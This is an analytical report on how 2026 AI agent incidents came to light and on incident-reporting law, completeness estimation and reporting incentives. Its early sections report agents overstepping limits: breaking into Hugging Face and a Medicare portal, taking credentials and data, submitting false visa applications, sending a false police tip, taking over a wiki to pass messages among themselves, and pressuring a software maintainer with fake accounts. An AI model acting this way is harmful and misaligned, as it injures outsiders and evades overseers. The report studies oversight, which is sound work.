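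*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission sent its first information requests in late August, to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the break-ins, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

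The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by early December, although the press was already using that word in October and Fischer and Presta use it too. Its spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said that proceedings against both companies could start in December or January. They also said that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

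The office knew what to ask about because it had received an early, private notice. The notice alone did not give officials enough information, and the first answers fell short too, but the office had the power to keep asking.

### Did EU law require the report?

Fischer and Presta, writing for the think tank CEPA, doubt that the AI Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, and they link there to an article by Herbosch and Bastians. That article argues that the Act did cover the break-in but may not cover the next one. Anyone who read only the CEPA article would misunderstand what Herbosch and Bastians concluded about this break-in.

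The case against a duty to report starts from the fact that the break-in killed or injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta also see no breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. But the agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, which a regulator could try to call serious harm to property. The easier argument for a duty rests on the Commission's non-binding guidance about cybersecurity breaches.

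The Act's exemption for research and testing may also have covered the models, but it is unclear how the exemption works when a model leaves a contained test and affects real systems. Lawmakers and legal experts told MLex (2026), a legal news service, that recent incidents had raised doubts about whether the law should cover technology still in testing.

OpenAI said that an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Because Sol had been released, OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exemption for the whole incident. Its argument would have been much stronger if an unreleased model had acted alone, so a law that covers the July incident might not cover a later one involving only unreleased models.

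In the Hugging Face case, the dispute had little practical effect because OpenAI told the AI Office anyway. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. A developer that relied on the narrow reading of the Act would be taking a risk, because the body that would fine it has published the broader one. The office may also be able to act without relying on the reporting duty. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, although legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

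### Two delays: finding out, then telling

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations "undetected" earlier in the year. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search old records or to publish, but Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports only the sequence of events.

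In October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. Officials had not processed any of the applications, and the department said that nobody had hacked its systems. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report that covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

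About four months passed between the first application and its discovery. Anthropic then told the department within about two weeks. The White House responded by calling notification "not optional", but most of the delay came before the company knew there was anything to report.

In the Australian case both delays were long. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service, where it read files and wrote some to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI knew for about a month before it notified the government by emailing a general public inbox. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the notice to September and quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable",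 though he considered its direct effects minor.

OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. The EU's Article 73 addresses this delay by allowing an incomplete first report. The inbox was a separate failure, which Australia could have prevented by publishing an address for AI incidents and having somebody on duty to read the messages.

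Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have notified Australia roughly two weeks earlier. The government would still have waited about ten weeks from the event, because OpenAI did not discover it until around August.

Google's delays were similar in length. In May, Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test that the outside lab Irregular was running, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The public heard about it on 18 September. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to disclose it, which would mean it had known since about late July. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing similar incidents. Google had become one of the few major labs without a disclosed lapse, as Sabin noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

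OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing cases unprompted. By 16 October its list had 19 entries, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That is far more than any mandate has visibly produced. But the company decides which cases to list and when, and readers cannot see what it left out.

### Reporters and outside researchers

Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Google already knew about the intrusions, so journalists prompted the disclosure but did not discover the intrusions themselves.

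The takeover of a German-language wiki became public in a similar way, except that outside researchers had found it first. OpenAI's agents had occupied the dormant wiki for two months in the spring and written roughly 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says the company's statement followed a Reuters report on the takeover. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

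The researchers could find the posts because the website was public. They could not have found the evidence from the Medicare portal or the visa forms, which was in private logs. Reporters face the same limit unless an insider talks to them.

METR has had better access than most outsiders. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it had documented dozens of other cases at all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

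### When the government runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, learned of an incident in July without needing a report, because it happened during a test the institute was running. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

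Its staff could also run the scenario again, which the recipient of a report usually cannot do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when they told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. A written account of the original event could not have shown whether that information would change the model's behaviour.

However, the test itself exposed an outsider to the attack. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. A government that tests for dangerous behaviour in this way can cause an incident itself, and someone then has to decide when to tell the public. GovAI's brief mentions an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, so the public knew the outline by 18 September. The institute published its detailed analysis in October.

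### Victims often had no idea

Hugging Face was unusual among the victims. It is a technology company with its own security team, and the intruders moved around its systems for days. It could describe the attack, though it needed OpenAI to identify the attacker.

A reporting system that relied on victims would have missed most of these incidents, or recorded them as spam or ordinary hacking. The State Department received 20 visa applications through a form that anyone can use, and learned where they came from when Anthropic called. The Philadelphia police received a homicide tip that presumably looked much like other bad tips. Australia's Medicare portal blocked an AI agent repeatedly before the agent got in, yet the government learned of the breach from OpenAI.

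### What the mandates contributed

harmoniousdiscourse argues that everything the public knows about AI systems escaping containment, it knows because somebody volunteered it. That goes slightly too far. Google spoke because a newspaper was about to, and researchers exposed the German wiki without OpenAI's help. But no incident in the table is known to have surfaced first through a compulsory report. GovAI makes the same observation and sees it as a sign of serious gaps, since several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

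The absence of published mandatory reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because these reports are mostly confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services could have received one in 2026 without the public knowing. The EU filing on the German wiki became public only because a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to reporters.

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident privately and quickly. It filed an incident report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard. It filed no formal report on a third incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv.

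OpenAI treated three incidents under the same law in three different ways. No court or regulator has yet said which of them the law covered, so in practice OpenAI decided each time. The wiki case is especially awkward because, as The Next Web points out, the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so there is no obvious reporting deadline.

Still, the EU's law appears to have helped. European officials were talking to both companies in July, while the US government learned in October of false visa applications made on its own website. Part of that difference is luck, since Anthropic had not yet discovered the applications in July. But both companies knew that the AI Office would soon be able to fine them, and they knew which office to contact.

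### The incidents nobody found

The table includes only cases that someone noticed and someone disclosed. It can show that a channel worked at least once and how long it took, but not what share of incidents any channel catches, because nobody knows how many incidents happened.

The dates are misleading in the same way. Most of the cases on OpenAI's list date from May or June, and Anthropic's first visa application was in May, but disclosures began in July and became frequent in September and October. Part of the rise came from companies going back through their records after the Hugging Face break-in, so it does not necessarily mean that AI agents suddenly began behaving worse. If the companies searched the records from some months more thoroughly than others, those months will look worse.

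The named cases in the table also come from only three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies may have had the most incidents, or they may have looked harder and faced more questions from journalists. A company that keeps poor logs and never searches them would not know of any incidents to disclose.

Independent searchers rarely found the same incidents in 2026. Frequent overlap would have suggested that few incidents remained undiscovered. Hugging Face and OpenAI each detected part of the same attack, but most of the other cases seem to have had only one finder each. The German wiki was on the open internet, and the agents had used it for two months before its discovery became public.

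## Completeness: how much of what happens is reported

Nobody knows how many AI incidents went undiscovered in 2026. Researchers in medicine and aviation have the same problem with side effects and bird strikes, and they have found ways to estimate how many go unreported.

If every report that someone sends arrives, the earlier formula for completeness shortens to three chances:

completeness = chance that someone notices the event × chance that they recognise it as reportable × chance that they file a report

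An event is reported only if someone notices it, recognises it as reportable and files a report. Suppose people notice 60 per cent of events, recognise half of those as reportable, and file reports on 40 per cent of the ones they recognise. Completeness is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. A law that raises filing from 40 to 80 per cent would double completeness to 24 per cent. Even if people reported every event they recognised as reportable, completeness would be only 30 per cent, because the other 70 per cent of events are either not noticed or not recognised.

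Raising completeness above 30 per cent requires detecting more events or making reportable ones easier to recognise. If better monitoring raised the share of events noticed to 90 per cent, and a simpler definition raised the share of those recognised as reportable to 80 per cent, completeness under the same law would rise to about 58 per cent.

The weakest step has the most room for improvement. In the original example, filing could rise two and a half times, recognition could double, and noticing could rise by only two-thirds. A mandate to file would therefore be the best single measure there, but it would achieve little where people already file most of what they recognise.

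The AI incidents of 2026 include failures at every step from noticing an incident to reporting it. Anthropic was slow to notice the visa applications. OpenAI did not recognise what its agents' message board meant, and it filed no formal report on RubyGems, though it may not have been required to.

### Drug reactions

Measuring completeness directly requires a second, more thorough count. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study 6 per cent had, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 2 to 18 per cent.

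Those figures include mild reactions, which a regulator could probably do without knowing about. Serious reactions were reported more completely in some settings. Five studies of general practice found a median completeness of 5 per cent for all reactions and 20 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, completeness was 5 per cent for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median completeness was 15 per cent.

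Even an unmistakable reaction can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The study found 674 episodes over six years, and the national reporting programme had received reports of 4 per cent of them. Hospital staff almost certainly noticed that something was badly wrong, but either did not connect it with a drug or made the connection and did not report it. At a single Australian centre, 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, so the low Canadian figure was not inevitable.

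### Vaccine reactions

*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) compared VAERS with the health records in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, dividing reports per dose by cases per dose.

One condition studied was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, VAERS had 86 reports from 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. The Datalink had 9 cases from about 1.48 million doses, or 6.08 per million. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a completeness of about 22 per cent.

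Researchers found that 76 per cent of cases of anaphylaxis (a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction) following the swine flu vaccine were reported, compared with between 13 and 27 per cent following six other vaccines.

These estimates are rough. The Datalink figure for Guillain-Barré after the HPV vaccine is based on a single case, so one more case would have cut the estimated completeness from 64 to about 32 per cent. For several vaccines the researchers knew how many doses manufacturers had shipped but not how many were given, which makes VAERS look less complete than it was. Some of the VAERS counts also included cases not checked against medical records, which has the opposite effect.

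Publicity may partly explain the 76 per cent. During the swine flu pandemic, officials printed details of VAERS on immunisation cards, and every state appointed a coordinator to promote reporting. The CDC also worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré, but this seems to have produced weaker results. 22 per cent of cases were reported after the swine flu vaccine, against 12 per cent after the seasonal flu vaccine of 2012–13.

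Timing may explain the difference. Anaphylaxis usually starts within minutes, sometimes before the patient has left the clinic. Guillain-Barré can begin weeks later, and the neurologist who diagnoses it may never learn about the vaccine. Publicity prompts people to file reports, but it has much less effect on a doctor who has no reason to suspect a connection.

### Aircraft and wildlife

The highest reporting rate comes from a largely voluntary system. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by the wildlife biologist Richard Dolbeer that the FAA receives reports of 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. The estimate covers only airports certificated for passenger service. Dolbeer's figure for all civil aviation in 2009–2013 was 47 per cent, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2015), so the reporting rate must be much lower for private flights than for airlines.

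A bird strike at a large airport has several possible witnesses and often leaves a carcass, so it can be reported even if the pilot doesn't notice it. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2014*, airport operations staff filed 54 per cent of the 2014 reports, pilots 20 per cent, air traffic controllers 17 per cent and airlines' operations staff 8 per cent. The FAA made filing easy with an online form and a phone app, and distributed more than 36,000 posters.

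Better reporting of wildlife strikes to aircraft mostly added minor ones. Reports of damage fell from 764 in 2000 to 581 in 2014, while total reports more than doubled. In 2024 there were 22,372 reports, and only 4 per cent mentioned damage, compared with 18 per cent in 1995. The birds reported in 2024 weighed 64 per cent less on average than those reported in 2000. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) takes the smaller birds as a sign that airports and pilots now report strikes they would once have ignored.

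Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting mandatory, because it already had enough reports to follow national trends. A system that receives reports of 47 per cent of bird strikes can follow a trend, as long as that percentage changes slowly. But an AI regulator watching for the first theft of a dangerous model would need the report of that particular theft, and a system with an average reporting rate of 47 per cent could easily miss it.

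| Event | Share reported | How researchers estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions of all kinds, 12 countries | 6% (median) | Intensive searches, checked against official reports |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | Count of 674 episodes |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Under 1% | VAERS against published studies |
| Anaphylaxis after seasonal flu vaccine | 13% | VAERS against health records |
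| Anaphylaxis after MMR vaccine | 25% | VAERS against health records |
| Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine | 47% | Capture-recapture, explained below |
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine | 68% | VAERS against published studies |
| Anaphylaxis after 2009 swine flu vaccine | 76% | VAERS against health records |
| Wildlife strikes, all US civil aviation | 47% | Dolbeer's estimate for 2009–2013 |
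| Wildlife strikes, commercial aircraft at certificated airports | 91% | Dolbeer's estimate |

Severity can help at all three steps. People notice an event that puts someone in hospital or stops an engine. Such an event is also more likely to meet the reporting threshold, and other people will ask whether anyone has reported it. The three chances multiply, so raising each from 50 to 90 per cent raises completeness from about 13 to 73 per cent. However, the Canadian skin reactions show that severity does not guarantee high completeness.

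Doctors probably also report more when a product is new, since they watch new products more closely and have less reason to report side effects already listed in the leaflet. The evidence for this is thinner. The swine flu vaccine was both new and heavily publicised, so its 76 per cent reporting rate could be due to either or both.

### What a legal duty adds

A duty to report mainly affects whether people report the incidents they recognize, though it may also improve recognition a little if the law defines incidents clearly and employers train their staff to use the definition.

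In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of Finnish health professionals, 50 of 132 respondents admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. A duty to report might change what those 50 do. But 55 respondents had never reported anything, and 43 of them said they would have reported a suspected reaction if they had ever recognised one. Some of the 43 may have had no reactions to see. Others probably saw reactions but mistook them for symptoms of the illness, and a penalty for not reporting would not have helped them recognise the reactions.

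Training might reduce under-reporting, since a 2009 review found that health professionals' knowledge and beliefs are strongly related to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues set out to update that review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

VAERS offers a rough test of mandatory reporting, because the 1986 vaccine injury law requires healthcare providers to report anaphylaxis after the MMR vaccine. Miller and colleagues estimate that VAERS receives reports of 25 per cent of these cases. Anaphylaxis is severe, starts quickly and is well known to anyone who gives injections, so failure to notice it can't explain much of the shortfall. Evidently, a legal duty doesn't guarantee that providers report the cases they notice.

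Miller and colleagues estimate that, among men aged 17 to 44, VAERS received reports of 55 per cent of Guillain-Barré cases after the swine flu vaccine in the US military, against 15 per cent among civilians. They suggest that the military's policy on reporting to VAERS may explain the difference. The estimates come from five military reports and eight civilian ones, and with two fewer reports the military figure would have been about 33 per cent. The armed forces also keep exact records of who received which vaccine, which may have helped doctors connect the illness to the vaccine.

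Since January 2012, air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of. These mandatory reports made up 7 per cent of all strike reports in 2014 and 9 per cent in 2024. According to Wei and Heim, the staff also added information about a similar number of strikes that others had already reported. Requiring reports from people well placed to hear about strikes has been useful, but voluntary reporters still supply most of the database.

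These duties fall on doctors and controllers. A manufacturer or an AI developer may report less under the same duty, because it has to report on its own product.

### Late reports

Completeness also depends on when it is measured, because a late report is missing until it arrives. The eight individual AI incidents described earlier had all begun by 31 July 2026, but at that point the public knew about only two of them, the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions by Anthropic's models. By mid-October it knew about all eight. Public reporting was therefore at most 25 per cent complete at the end of July, and less if other incidents are still undiscovered.

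A strict filing deadline would not have changed the July figure much, because in at least three of the other six cases the developer had not yet discovered the incident.

### Estimating what nobody found

Nobody has made a thorough count of AI incidents, so regulators can't check a reporting system against one. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total without a thorough count. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. The method also works with two lists of incidents, and it produced the 47 per cent figure for bowel obstruction after the rotavirus vaccine.

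Suppose one source lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. Then 12 of the second source's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent, are also on the first list. If the second list is a fair sample of everything that happened, the first list contains about 30 per cent of everything. Its 60 incidents are therefore 30 per cent of a total of 200. In general,

estimated total = (incidents on the first list × incidents on the second list) ÷ incidents on both

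which here is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents. The remaining 112 are on neither list.

The estimate depends heavily on how many incidents appear on both lists. With 8 shared incidents it would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95 per cent range in this example is roughly 115 to 285. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and the analyst has to match entries correctly. If one list describes "a chatbot error at a bank" and the other names the bank, the analyst may count one incident as two, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate.

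The most important assumption is that the sources find incidents independently. Suppose the people who keep the second list copy some entries from the first, so that the overlap is 24 instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. The lists now contain 76 different incidents, so together they seem 76 per cent complete, but if the true total is still 200, they are 38 per cent complete. If the second list consists entirely of copies, the formula gives a total of 60, and the first list appears complete.

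This can happen even when sources don't copy each other directly. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news coverage, so one widely syndicated article can put the same incident into both. A large overlap between such databases reflects their shared news coverage more than a shortage of undiscovered incidents. Dramatic incidents also tend to appear on every list and dull ones on none, which again makes the estimated total too small.

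An estimate from two news-based lists is therefore best read as a minimum, and only for the kind of incident that journalists can learn about. An intrusion recorded only in a developer's private logs cannot appear on either list, so the formula cannot account for it. If incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the other, for example because companies tell a regulator only about incidents that have stayed out of the press, the overlap is too small and the estimated total is too large.

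There were too few incidents in 2026 for the calculation to be reliable. Developers seem to have found five of the eight: Hugging Face, Medicare, the visa applications, the police tip and Anthropic's three intrusions. Outsiders found three: Hugging Face, the German wiki and the attack during the UK test. It is unclear who found Google's intrusions. Only Hugging Face is on both lists, so the estimated total is 5 × 3 ÷ 1 = 15. But OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it. If they turn out to have found it independently, the wiki would also be on both lists, and the estimate would fall to 6 × 3 ÷ 2 = 9.

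A regulator could do better by arranging two separate searches. It might ask a developer to search its logs for unauthorised access during a given month, and ask the organisations that the developer's agents contacted to search their own logs for the same period. Neither side would see the other's results before finishing its own search.

### Who can notice harm from AI

Capture-recapture needs reports from parties that observe different things, and the parties involved with AI do. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across the developer, cloud providers, other companies that build on the model and the applications that use its output, so nobody sees all of them.

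| Who | What they are well placed to notice | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Odd actions or reasoning in its logs, security alerts, patterns across many customers | What happened after the output left its systems |
| A business using the model | Deleted files, wrong orders, complaints from its own customers | The same failure at other businesses, and often its cause |
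| A user | Bad advice, flattery, a wrong answer on a subject they know | Errors they cannot check, and whether other users get them too |
| A stranger | A hacked server, a false accusation, a rejected application | That AI had anything to do with it |

The developer's logs are the richest of these sources. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually lack evidence such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, which can reveal why it acted as it did. But logs record what the system did and may contain nothing about the consequences. A chatbot that gives somebody dangerous medical advice in a calm, polite conversation may not set off any alarm. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some diffuse harms come to light only if the people affected report them.

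Automated monitoring also misses faults inside the company's own service. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues), Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people, mostly engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services.

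The incidents were faults in a service, and few resemble the harms that AI laws cover. In a set of high-severity cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half were slow or failing services and more than a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent involved bad output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. These cases are the closest to what an AI regulator would care about, and users often spotted them.

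The 38.3 per cent is also a share of only the incidents Microsoft knew about, so it doesn't measure how many the company missed. Monitoring may have improved since, because almost half of the AI services in the data were still in development or preview. Still, if Microsoft had relied on automated alarms alone, it could have missed more than a third of the incidents it knew about. False alarms were also more common among the AI incidents that monitors raised (11 per cent) than among those that people raised (6.6 per cent).

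Strangers are the hardest group to include in a reporting system because, like the Philadelphia police, they may not suspect that AI is involved. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses using their agents keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. An investigator could use those logs to trace a stranger's complaint to a particular agent, if the stranger suspected enough to complain.

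## Reporter incentives: silence, candour and over-reporting

A company that has noticed an incident and recognised it as reportable still has to decide whether to file a report. This choice matters because few others will tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent.

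Some simple arithmetic shows how hard a legal duty pushes on that choice. Suppose a report costs the company R in bad publicity, legal claims and staff time. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, which happens with probability q, the company pays R anyway, plus a fine, F. A company that cares only about money will report when R is less than q × (R + F), which is the same as

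q > R ÷ (R + F).

If R is $10 million and F is $1 million, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects silence to cost 0.8 × $11 million, or $8.8 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of reporting.

A safe harbour, a legal promise that a prompt and honest reporter will face reduced penalties or none, lowers R. If it cuts R to $1 million for every company, including those that hide incidents, a 50 per cent chance of discovery is enough to justify reporting. A well-drafted safe harbour can lower that threshold further by protecting only companies that report. If an honest reporter pays $1 million and a company caught hiding an incident pays the full $11 million, reporting is cheaper once q, the chance of discovery, is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent.

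### What California's fine is worth

The $1 million in the example is also the maximum fine for each violation of SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, ties the amount to severity and lets only California's Attorney General sue. A false statement about the incident could count as a second violation, which would lower the required chance of discovery to 10 ÷ 12, or 83 per cent.

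Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The table keeps R at $10 million and assumes that a court would impose the maximum fine.

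| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed before reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, as passed | $1 million | 91% |
| New York RAISE, later violation | $3 million | 77% |
| California SB 53, before amendment | $10 million | 50% |
| California SB 1047, first violation, $100 million of computing | $10 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, provider of a general-purpose model with $1 billion in turnover | $30 million | 25% |

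R varies by case. California keeps developers' reports out of its public records, which removes some of the publicity. If that brought R down to $2 million, the $1 million fine would be enough to deter silence once the chance of detection reached 67 per cent.

Even 67 per cent looks high for California. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose and the government checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Active monitoring would raise q directly.

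### What the arithmetic leaves out

Whistleblowers matter because q depends on how many people know. Suppose 50 employees know about an incident and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. With 120 employees, it is 91 per cent. In practice, people don't decide independently, since a resignation can encourage others and a threatening letter from a lawyer can silence a whole team.

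Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's bill reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection. The legislature's analysis confirms that contractors are no longer covered at all, although a contractor who runs safety tests may know as much as an employee.

The formula also ignores reputation. Customers and investors may forgive an accident but not a cover-up. If discovery of a cover-up cost the company a further $20 million in lost business, the $1 million fine would be enough to deter silence at a 32 per cent chance of discovery (10 ÷ 31). A developer that will need an agency's goodwill next year also has a reason to be honest with it this year, even about an incident that would probably have stayed secret.

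Some people report because they think it is part of their job. Engineers, doctors and pilots learn professional codes that include a duty to report, and many would find the calculation above distasteful.

The formula assumes that a company already knows what happened, but a company can choose how much to find out. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A duty to report may therefore achieve less if the reports can be used in court.

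### Cruise and Honda

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, within a day and again after ten days. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month.

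The fines Cruise paid were small. Its consent order with NHTSA set a civil penalty of $1.5 million and records that the company later added missing details to four reports. Cruise paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to obstruct the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the case, citing the company's later internal investigation and offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

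Cruise lost much more outside court. Fortune (2024) reported that California withdrew Cruise's driverless licence and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors left the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it blamed cost and competition. The crash alone might have led to some of these losses, so it is hard to say how much harm the omission did, but the $2 million in fines was surely the smaller part of it.

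Under the formula, Cruise should have told NHTSA everything. The crash happened on a city street and the car carried cameras, so q, the chance of discovery, was close to 100 per cent. The people who wrote the reports either badly misjudged that chance or did not make the calculation. A higher fine would have made little difference in either case.

In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $70 million, in two penalties of $35 million, each the legal maximum at the time. The first, for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, came to about $20,000 per unreported claim. The second was for failing to report warranty claims and customer campaigns. Honda blamed data-entry and coding errors and an overly narrow reading of what the law required.

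Some of Honda's omissions may have been honest mistakes, but a company has little reason to look for mistakes that save it trouble. Vague rules also make such mistakes easier to defend. Wei and Heim describe how car makers responded to unclear NHTSA requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

Legislators risk the same vagueness with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal AI framework for basing its liability and whistleblower provisions on "severe risk" without defining the term. The institute also points to the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported. If a company thinks it has an even chance of persuading a court that it had no duty to report, it will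 treat a $1 million fine as $500,000, and the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 91 to 95 per cent.

### Data breaches: did a duty to tell regulators help?

Cruise and Honda are two cases that came to light. Data breach laws allow a broader test, because US states adopted different rules at different times. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted average of states that had not, with weights chosen so that the two rates of identity-theft complaints matched closely before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between those rates after adoption.

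| Rule | Change in identity-theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for telling the people affected | −9.3% |
| Duty covers encrypted data stolen along with its key | −11.5% |
| People affected may sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

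(Wei and Heim give 10.1 per cent for the duty to tell regulators, perhaps from an earlier draft.)

The encryption rule fits the formula well. Most states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and many had no rule for cases where thieves also took the key, which makes the encryption useless. A company in such a state could argue that it had no duty to report. With F at zero, the formula gives 100 per cent, so silence never costs the company more than reporting. Complaints fell most in states that closed the loophole.

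The study measures identity theft complaints, though, not how many breaches companies reported. Complaints may have fallen because companies that expected to face an attorney general improved their security, or because regulators helped victims protect themselves. Kesari says the method can't separate these two explanations.

Researchers disagree about the effects of breach laws. Kesari describes one study that found no effect on breaches or identity theft, and another that linked encryption rules and deadlines to more identity theft. The evidence that a duty to tell regulators reduces harm is encouraging but far from settled.

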